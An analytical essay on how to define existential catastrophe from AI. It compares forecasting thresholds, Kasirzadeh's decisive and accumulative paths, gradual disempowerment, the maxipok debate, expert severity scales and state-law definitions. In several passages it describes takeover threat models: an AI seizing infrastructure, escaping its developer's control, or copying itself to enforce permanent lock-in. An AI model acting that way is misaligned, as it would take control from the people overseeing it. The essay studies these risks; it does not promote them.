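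The word "permanent" could be hard to apply, since nobody living under a new dictatorship can know that it will never fall. The most workable reading is that the loss has to look permanent, or very nearly permanent, on the available evidence. A takeover can then count as existential despite a small chance of escape, but a disaster that people could expect to recover from within two centuries does not.

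### Thresholds that people can count

Nobody can measure the expected value of the future, so forecasters usually count deaths. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and its definition of extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters said 9% and 1%. For AI alone, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12%, four times their figure for extinction. Superforecasters put it at 2.13%, more than five times their own figure for extinction.

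These thresholds have a great practical advantage. A population count could settle whether more than a tenth of humanity had died, whereas no one could ever finish checking whether a loss was permanent. But they sort some events quite differently from Greaves's definition:

| Event | Tournament catastrophe? | Tournament extinction? | Existential by Greaves's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills half of humanity in a year, and the survivors are likely to rebuild | Yes | No | No |
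| A pandemic quickly leaves 4,000 people, who are likely to rebuild | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sudden collapse leaves 100 million people at subsistence level for good | Yes | No | Yes |
| A permanent and brutal world dictatorship takes power with few deaths | No | No | Yes |

The case in the second row is unlikely, and 5,000 is a sensible stand-in for extinction. The fourth row shows a more serious gap. The probability of existential catastrophe doesn't have to lie between the figures for extinction and for 10% deaths. A forecaster who expected AI to take permanent control without killing many people could rate existential catastrophe as more likely than either.

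The choice of outcomes may also affect how much people appear to disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, people worried about AI gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while sceptics gave 0.12%. The organisers also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The medians for these were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Because the period and the set of outcomes changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the narrower gap. Still, many of the sceptics thought that AI could go very badly for humanity without causing an existential catastrophe this century.

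### Kasirzadeh's two paths

Greaves's definitions all describe an *event*. Ord more strictly takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excludes any mere combination of bad ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes this passage from Ord. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this view has led people to overlook half of the problem.

In the usual story, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. It takes control of computers, factories and power supplies, growing more capable each time, until nobody can stop it. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

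Kasirzadeh explains the accumulative path with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. It has four steps:

- An initial disturbance occurs somewhere, such as a fault in a widely used AI model.
- The disturbance spreads along existing connections, as when one bank's losses become another's.
- Disturbances from different sources meet and amplify each other, and each one leaves society less able to correct the next.
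- Past some threshold, a small additional shock changes the whole system abruptly.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices have become a route for cyberattacks, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. None of this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust any source of information, so governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

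The decisive and accumulative paths to existential catastrophe differ in where the trouble starts (one AI or many), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular sectors), and how it develops (a rapid takeover or a slow loss of resilience). To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI, similar to the rules on nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, she wants many regulators who watch their own sectors and share what they find, so that someone notices when the harms begin to add up.

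Her view raises a difficulty for any definition based on events. Suppose ten setbacks each destroy 20% of the remaining expected value. None of them comes close to a threshold of 50%, but together they destroy 89%. Greaves's version with two dates can handle this if the dates are far enough apart to include all ten. An early setback may also make the others almost inevitable. Most of the expected value would then be lost at that moment, and Ord's decisive event would have happened without anyone noticing.

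The argument is weaker on recovery. To the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of civilizations before, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. In her scenario for 2040, she likewise explains in detail how everything could fail at once, but says much less about why the survivors could not rebuild in a hundred or a thousand years.

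Kasirzadeh concludes that treating social and existential risks as separate is "epistemically unsound". Her account shows that we cannot divide the *causes* into social and existential ones, because disinformation or mass unemployment could contribute to either result. But her hypothesis ends in an "unrecoverable collapse", so stating it requires distinguishing collapses that humanity recovers from and those it does not.

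### Losing control without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) better explains why a slow loss might be permanent. Its scenario doesn't require a collapse, a trigger or a power-seeking AI. Economies and governments could keep functioning very well while gradually ceasing to serve people.

Their argument starts with why large institutions serve human interests. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more. Companies need workers, and about 60% of US national income pays for labour, which gives workers money to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs loyal security forces, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

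AI could remove this dependence. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI will outcompete one that doesn't, and a country that automates its army may overtake one that relies on people. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models the same process as involving many agents and no single defining event.

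In that 2025 model, AI displaces workers until many cannot afford to live, and most of the risk management has to happen after AI is in wide use.

The loss would be hard to reverse because people would lose the tools they might use to reverse it. A strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers, and a government that can predict unrest can stop a protest before it starts. Some remedies might make things worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

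Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. They also describe the final result as "global and permanent". That claim would make the result existential, but it has the least direct support. The mechanisms they propose explain why people would find it hard to regain control, but not why a later war, technical failure or split among the powerful would never give people another chance.

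*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is mainly about resistance. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are also highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and institutions, and he doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to disempower everyone.

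These are good reasons to doubt a smooth slide into disempowerment, but they do less to rule out disempowerment itself. The loom-breakers did not stop the looms, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, perhaps for good, and that people could still lose control of AI permanently. Kulveit's group considers whether people would notice and resist. They reply that resistance has worked in the past because those in power needed the people resisting, and that nobody has yet seen what happens when those in power don't need them.

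Timing also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the two groups in its 2023 project when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, which would give people four more centuries to change course.

### One country loses control of its government

In a hypothetical democracy of 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, AI takes over most jobs, and taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages. Ministries use AI to draft laws that few people can understand. The police use it to identify likely protest organisers before they act. Elections continue, but whichever party wins relies on the same systems for advice and changes very little. When the government cuts benefits and restricts the press, voters have no effective way to object.

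This is a societal-scale harm, and a severe one. It would have to meet three further conditions before it counted as existential.

Citizens' loss of influence over their government would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. Governments that ignore their citizens have often fallen through coups, lost wars, economic crises or quarrels over who should rule next. AI might protect a regime against some of these, for example by replacing soldiers who could change sides. Calling the loss permanent would require reason to think that AI protected the regime against nearly all such threats, including pressure from abroad.

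The harm would also have to reach beyond the country's borders. As long as the other 99% of humanity governs itself, most of the future is still open. The harm could become global if this country conquered or dominated the rest, or if competition pushed other countries to automate their own governments too. Kulveit's group worries about the second possibility, because countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence might fall behind those that kept them. Jedlička's point about diverging institutions is the best reason to think at least some countries would resist this pressure.

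Finally, the future under these systems would have to be far worse than the one humanity could otherwise expect. If the systems kept treating people well, the result might not be existential under Greaves's definition, since most of the value could remain. Sienicki and Sienicki would still count it, because they treat permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome in its own right. The two definitions conflict here, so anyone assessing AI risk should say which one they are using.

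Greaves's formula roughly shows how far the example is from the line. Suppose the country's people account for 1% of the future's expected value. If the erosion is permanent but stays within the country, the loss is at most about 1%. If there is also a 10% chance that it leads to a permanent worldwide system that destroys nearly everything of value, the expected loss is about 11%. The loss reaches the 50% threshold only when the chance of that worldwide outcome is about one in two. Below that, the erosion raises existential risk, possibly by a great deal, but is not itself an existential catastrophe.

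Societal-scale harm and existential catastrophe therefore differ in their outcomes, and the same cause can lead to either. A cyberattack on power grids might mean a few terrible weeks for a resilient society, while in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario it starts the final collapse. An AI's sudden attempt to seize power could also end in a recoverable disaster if people managed to shut the system down. Officials who protect one country's elections from AI may be reducing existential risk, even though the loss of those elections would not be an existential catastrophe by itself.

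## The objection that futures do not divide into two groups

Greaves needs a threshold because a disaster could destroy any share of the future's value, from almost none to almost all. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule ignores the difference between a mediocre future and a superb one, because both count as OK.

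Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, pointed out a gap in the case for maxipok. The future's enormous size makes how it goes very important, but doesn't show that preventing catastrophe is the best way to improve it. People might also cause smaller "trajectory changes", lasting shifts in how the world develops. One of his examples is the US Constitution, which its framers could easily have written differently and which is now hard to amend.

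Bostrom replied that getting stuck forever in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He also warned that one could keep weakening maxipok until it became "maximize expected good", which is true but gives no guidance. But he conceded that if plausible futures varied continuously from bad to good, existential risk would be "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices".

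The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi build on this concession in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They think maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which says that possible futures fall into two clusters, one very good and one nearly worthless, and that nobody can move an outcome outside both clusters. They reject Dichotomy and therefore reject maxipok.

### Two ways to improve the future

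MacAskill and Assadi compare any action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. The action's overall impact is:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and no existential catastrophe happens. Kb is the same value under the baseline.

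The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. The formula sets the value of a future after a catastrophe at zero.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If this is the only existential risk and Kb is 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

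(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The world government makes things worse overall, by 4% of the value of a future without catastrophe. It is still the better choice under maxipok, because the rule depends only on the first term.

The answer depends on how much extinction risk the world government would eliminate. If it eliminated a 10% risk, the total would be +0.05, and at 5% the two effects would balance. With Ord's estimate of 3% for engineered pandemics, the total is still negative, at −0.02. The size of the future does not change the sign, because it multiplies both terms. Counting 10^16 future lives makes extinction and a permanent 5% loss worse by the same factor.

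If Dichotomy were true, a 5% loss could not happen. Every future in the good cluster would be worth about the same, so Kx would nearly equal Kb and the second term would almost disappear. An authoritarian world government might still move the future into the worthless cluster, but that would already count as existential risk under maxipok.

### Would surviving civilizations converge?

Bostrom himself suggested, in defence of Dichotomy, that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%.

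They doubt this because power might end up with one immortal dictator, who could learn what is morally best and not care. The dictator could also avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The value of the future would then depend on the dictator's preferences, and could be almost anything.

An economic version of the defence is harder to dismiss. The argument is that people eventually have all the personal comforts they want, but someone who wants to do good can always do more, so extremely rich people might spend nearly all their extra wealth on moral goals even if they cared about them only slightly. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never run out. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others may have mistaken moral goals and spend their fortunes building more and more temples to a favourite god.

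MacAskill and Assadi posted a summary of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter expected more agreement among people who want to do whatever turns out to be right, because they could pool their evidence and end up with similar views. The commenter accepted that this wouldn't work for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, new facts won't settle their dispute.

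### A ceiling on value

Another defence is that there may be a limit to how good the world can be. Under one such theory, an outcome's value rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace. Few people would swap it for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If this utopia is close to the ceiling, many surviving civilizations might get close to it too.

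However, the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to reach, but high enough that the world isn't close to it today, or humanity would have little to gain by surviving. The theory also makes the value of an action today depend on how happy ancient peoples or distant aliens were, because their wellbeing counts towards the total.

Suffering is a bigger problem, because making a hellish world ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, so badness apparently has no lower limit. Futures in which humanity survives could then range from wonderful to unimaginably bad, with no reason to form two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi put the number of star systems within reach at about 10^22. If the utopia is already near the upper limit of value but the badness of suffering keeps growing with scale, even a one in 10^22 chance that someone fills all those systems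 with suffering could outweigh everything good about survival. The theory would then favour extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

The same forum commenter thought that vast numbers of miserable lives were unlikely, since people who would rather be dead could end their lives. This argument is weaker for animals and for digital minds whose owners won't let them end their lives. An outcome can also be very unlikely and still have a probability above one in 10^22.

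### If only the best futures count

The remaining defence allows for any differences among surviving civilizations. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium were thousands of times better than the other things people might plausibly make, a future full of it would be superb and nearly all others would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

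MacAskill and Assadi argue that futures need not divide into two groups even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably produces cars. The likely value of the future depends on how people will use resources, and they choose those uses deliberately.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived brightness of a light or loudness of a sound rises much more slowly than its physical strength, and pleasure may do the same.

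MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between a guarantee of ten years as good as the best moments of a person's life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience physically possible, and otherwise ten years of neutral experience. They expect most people to prefer the guarantee, or at least to be unsure, which suggests that the best possible experience doesn't seem a thousand times better than the best people have now. One defence against this is that nobody has had that experience, and humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this defence.

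### Shared resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium is thousands of times better than anything else, different groups might control different parts of space. If groups producing valorium held 30% of all resources, the future would be worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising their share to 31% would make the future better without preventing any existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi consider this one of the two main problems for Dichotomy.

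The forum commenter replied that dividing resources among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy, because differences between groups would average out. If each of four equal groups has an independent 50% chance of producing valorium, the share of resources devoted to it has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 10,000 equal groups, the standard deviation is half a point, so nearly all surviving futures would have about the same value.

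That reply works only if the groups' choices are independent. If they all inherited their values from the same few AI systems, for example, changing those systems would change the average. Dichotomy also requires that people cannot shift the good cluster. If better moral education raised every group's chance from 50% to 51%, the whole cluster would move up.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows enough about these questions to be confident in Dichotomy. If some plausible theories predict two clusters and others predict a wide spread, averaging their predictions will put some probability in the middle.

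This weakens Dichotomy, but maxipok can still hold under a fair amount of doubt about it. Suppose someone is 90% confident in Dichotomy and expects the world government to cost 5% of the future's value only if Dichotomy is false. The expected total is 0.01 − (0.1 × 0.05), or +0.005, so the world government is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile only when confidence in Dichotomy falls below 80%. This calculation assumes that the future has the same value under every theory and that the government would not increase the risk of a worthless future.

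Some theories might deserve extra weight because they imply that more is at stake. MacAskill and Assadi test five ways of comparing value between theories. None makes the best futures better if value has a reasonably low ceiling, but two do if valorium is vastly better than everything else. Under those two methods, a theory on which valorium is 100,000 times better would outweigh one on which it is 1,000 times better, and a theory on which it is ten billion times better would outweigh both. Expected value would then have no limit, which they take as a reason to distrust the two methods.

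### Whether smaller changes last

Another defence of maxipok does not rely on Dichotomy. Perhaps only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, and the effects of everything else, including world wars and dictatorships, eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism.

They first point out that it would support the rule of maximising the chance that a civilization originating with humans survives, which is narrower than maxipok. If AI killed everyone and built its own civilization, that civilization would still have originated with humans. A persistence sceptic who followed this rule would therefore have no reason to work on preventing an AI takeover, which many people concerned about existential risk consider their top priority.

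MacAskill and Assadi also think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check itself against earlier versions. Space settlement could also make a division of territory permanent. Attacking another star system would be difficult over interstellar distances, and defenders could put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Even a dictator who held power for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, develop AGI during those twenty and then use it to stay in power forever.

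The required permanence is extreme. Suppose the world government in their example has a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing each century, after which humanity fully recovers. It would last about 100,000 years on average, or 0.01% of the billion years that Bostrom assumed. The expected loss would be 0.0005% of the future's value, so eliminating a 1% risk of extinction would be worth about 2,000 times as much as eliminating the risk of this government. For the government to have an even chance of lasting the full billion years, its risk of collapse per century would have to be about one in 14 million. If humanity's future is much shorter, as Thorstad argues, the same government would last for a larger share of it, and the difference between the two risks would be smaller.

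The forum commenter gave two reasons why an AGI enforcer might not be so reliable. It would keep learning about the world, and new evidence might change how it understood its own goals. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, and over a very long time a random action might let people escape. A well-designed enforcer could guard against both, but nobody has built one.

*Beyond Existential Risk* therefore makes a good case that lock-in is possible, but a weaker case that people can predict its effects. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that it is extremely hard for anyone today to predictably affect the world trillions of years from now. (Longtermists are people who give great weight to the distant future.) Extinction is an exception, because its effect on humanity is easy to predict however far ahead one looks.

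### Lock-in as a rival priority

If lock-in is likely, people can try to change when it happens or what becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international agreements to slow AGI, treaties that expire unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. To improve what becomes permanent, they would spread control of AGI among several countries and companies, encourage moral debate before any irreversible decision, and keep would-be dictators away from the institutions that might last.

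Some of this work also reduces existential risk. Delaying AGI gives researchers more time to make it safe, and stopping a dictator may prevent a permanent tyranny. The two priorities conflict mainly in cases like the world government, where protecting against extinction also causes a permanent loss.

MacAskill and Assadi want people to prioritise "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A decision that removed a 0.1% chance of extinction would meet that threshold, and so would one that made every surviving future 0.1% better. Unlike a level on a severity scale, the category combines how bad an outcome would be with how much people can do about it.

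Another forum participant argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent. Maxipok is useful here because governments can follow it without agreeing on those values. MacAskill and Assadi's proposals to postpone lock-in partly share this advantage, since rivals can agree to leave a decision open.

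A reader who commented on the newsletter version of MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* made the more basic complaint that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. People disagree about whether to slow AI down or to press on and solve its safety problems before someone less careful builds it. The complaint is fair, but anyone trying to improve what gets locked in has to make the same choice about AI and then predict much more.

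### A strict principle or a heuristic

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling maxipok false. He treats it as a heuristic, and Bostrom himself called it a rule of thumb "at best". A heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, so it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives. "Strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle, can be false, and Cotton-Barratt also rejects it.

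The distinction matters because MacAskill and Assadi test a demanding version of maxipok. On this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. They illustrate this with 90% and 88% of the maximum possible impact. One important exception would refute this principle but not a rule of thumb, which can survive many. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that MacAskill and Assadi openly substitute this version for Bostrom's in the full paper. He objects that the paper shows better actions may exist without showing that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed maxipok.

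He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most things that could become locked in, with predictable long-term effects, would leave the future worth less than 10% of what it would otherwise be. They would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't.

His earlier post *Beyond Maxipok* explains why futures might cluster. Getting close to the best future requires many correct decisions, which a civilization is very unlikely to make by luck. The great futures are therefore those in which some process makes good decisions systematically, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right. Civilizations without one might survive, but their futures would be worth little by comparison.

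This is a better defence of clustering than the claim that all good enough civilizations converge, because it allows for dictators and mistaken moralities. It also gives people a goal besides survival, which Cotton-Barratt calls "good reflective governance", meaning institutions that can keep correcting their values and decisions. He thinks nobody understands it well enough to establish it yet, and that a premature attempt might lock in something flawed. For now, he favours encouraging honesty, cooperation and careful thought.

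The weaker Dichotomy still depends on his figure of 10%, which he supports with intuition rather than evidence. If most locked-in futures were worth half as much as the best one, MacAskill and Assadi would be right that improving them could matter as much as preventing extinction.

### What a continuum does to the top category

A severity scale doesn't require maxipok, because ranking extinction above a recession doesn't commit anyone to spending all their effort on extinction. But the scale needs a boundary, and Dichotomy would make it much easier to draw. If every final outcome were either excellent or nearly worthless, Greaves's thresholds of 50% and 90% would sort them the same way. The only difficult cases would be those where recovery was uncertain.

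If futures vary continuously, a permanent loss of 51% of humanity's prospects is existential at the lower threshold and a loss of 49% is not, although the two are almost equally bad. The category then depends on a convenient cutoff, as "hurricane" does. Meteorologists call a tropical storm a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 74 miles per hour, even though winds of 73 do nearly the same damage. The label is still useful for warnings, as long as nobody treats a storm just below the cutoff as harmless.

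Extinction itself remains sharp, because nobody has to estimate a lost share of value to tell whether any humans are alive.

But a sharp boundary can be in the wrong place. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which an AI takes control and preserves a few humans, much as people conserve giant pandas, but which is otherwise worth almost nothing. A scale that puts only extinction at the top would rank this future too low.

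The world government's permanent 5% loss is a good test of severity scales. It affects all future generations without ruining their lives, so it belongs in the pan-generational, endurable cell of Bostrom's 2013 grid. It doesn't fit neatly into any of Grey and Segerie's three levels. It isn't catastrophic in their sense, because humanity never recovers what it lost. If their phrase "full potential" is taken literally, the loss is existential, which puts it on the same level as extinction.

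## Severity levels in expert surveys, company frameworks and laws

Most of the severity scales that governments, companies and survey researchers use for AI have no separate existential level, which avoids the problem of where to draw its boundary. Depending on the scale, the top level begins at anywhere from 50 casualties to a million deaths, and it includes extinction along with every other disaster above that threshold.

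### One level for everything catastrophic

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2026 survey of 272 experts, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The researchers asked about 24 AI risks, from biased decisions to new weapons, using a list from MIT that puts each risk in only one category. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, has published the scale, which defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them appear below.

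| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
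| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. The top level therefore includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths, a pandemic that kills two million people, a dictatorship that never ends, and extinction.

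Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards against AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and weapons design, and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, both estimates fell to 12%, but all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

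*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns against adding these percentages together, because the same disaster could count under several risks. The experts may have been more worried than most of their colleagues, since some volunteered for the survey and all rated only risks in their own fields. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

### What the researchers say about their own scale

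The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their scale. They first set the catastrophic threshold for financial loss at $10 billion, but pilot tests showed that some AI risks may already cost more than that every year. Raising the threshold to $100 billion left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level. They describe 10% as a convenient reference point and say that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks above or below it.

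They also doubt that harms on the same level are equally bad. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. A financial loss can also be much less severe than the deaths on its level. At $7 million per life, the lowest US Department of Transportation figure that Shulman and Thornley used, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $7 trillion, which is 70 times the $100 billion loss that also counts as catastrophic.

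Experts may therefore have had different events in mind when they gave points to the top level. The published 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information, for example, combines the answers of experts who may have imagined different outcomes. Some may have pictured a million deaths, and others the "global breakdown of truth and trust" that the scale lists under harmful content.

The scale also makes the results hard to compare with other forecasts. The researchers note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but those forecasts were about the death of some 800 million people. The Delphi experts may have given higher estimates because they were much more pessimistic or because they were asked about smaller disasters. The scale has no level near 800 million deaths, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

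### How much information the top level loses

Suppose that all 21.5 points for dangerous capabilities refer to disasters that kill exactly one million people. The expected number of deaths is 0.215 × 1 million, or 215,000. Now suppose that 3 of the 21.5 points refer to extinction. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the expected number is:

(0.185 × 1 million) + (0.03 × 8.2 billion) ≈ 246 million

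This is more than 1,100 times as many deaths, but the survey result is 21.5% in both cases. The calculation counts only people alive today, so the difference would be even larger for anyone who accepts Parfit's argument.

Three percentage points is a deliberately high figure, and the difference shrinks as the chance of extinction falls. At 0.02%, the AI experts' median for 2030 in the 2022 tournament, extinction would add about 1.6 million expected deaths to the original 215,000. At the superforecasters' 0.0001%, it would add only about 8,200. Extinction adds more expected deaths than the million-death disasters only if its probability is above roughly one in 38,000. For someone confident that the probability is lower, a single top level would leave out little, at least when counting only people alive today.

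The combined level also makes it hard to judge safeguards. In the survey, practical measures cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. If extinction made up 3 of the original 21.5 percentage points and the measures prevented only smaller disasters, expected deaths would stay at about 246 million. If the measures removed all the extinction risk, expected deaths would fall to 120,000. A government choosing between programmes with these two effects would see the same improvement in the survey's figures.

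Averaging the scores loses even more information. The researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and report a mean for each risk. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. Counting only deaths, the first risk kills at most 99 people, while the second kills at least 500,000 in expectation. In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers both scored 3.49, although their estimated chances of catastrophe were 21.5% and 16.6%, respectively.

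Even with a sixth level for existential risk, the average would still hide that risk. If 3 of the 21.5 percentage points at level 5 moved to level 6, the mean score would rise only from 3.49 to 3.52. Researchers would have to report the probability of level 6 separately to make the difference visible.

### Cox's objection to risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table with levels of probability along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each box has a colour or score that indicates how urgent its risks are. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that such tables can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem he called range compression.

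One box in a risk matrix might hold every event that has a 1% to 10% chance of happening and would kill at least a million people. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 10% chance of extinction would both go in that box. Their expected death tolls are 10,000 and 820 million, so the second risk is 82,000 times as large.

Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Matrices perform worst when the most severe hazards are also the least likely. Cox showed that using one can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks plausibly follow this pattern, since minor failures happen daily and most forecasters consider extinction unlikely.

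The Delphi survey improves on an ordinary matrix by collecting numerical probabilities from its experts, so it compresses only severity into broad levels. This compression is most serious at the top level, which has no upper limit short of the whole human population. A separate level for extinction would only partly fix this. The catastrophic level would still run from one million deaths to billions, but it would no longer include extinction, the only outcome that leaves nobody to try to do better later.

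### What counts as catastrophic in California and New York

Legal definitions start much lower. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of the most computationally expensive AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

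- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses almost the same definition as California's SB 53. Both states had earlier considered a threshold of 100 people. A California State Assembly committee analysis reports that number for SB 53, and *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a January critique by the law firm Burgher Gray, reports it for New York's original act. Halving the number made the laws stricter, but both figures are far below the scale of an existential catastrophe.

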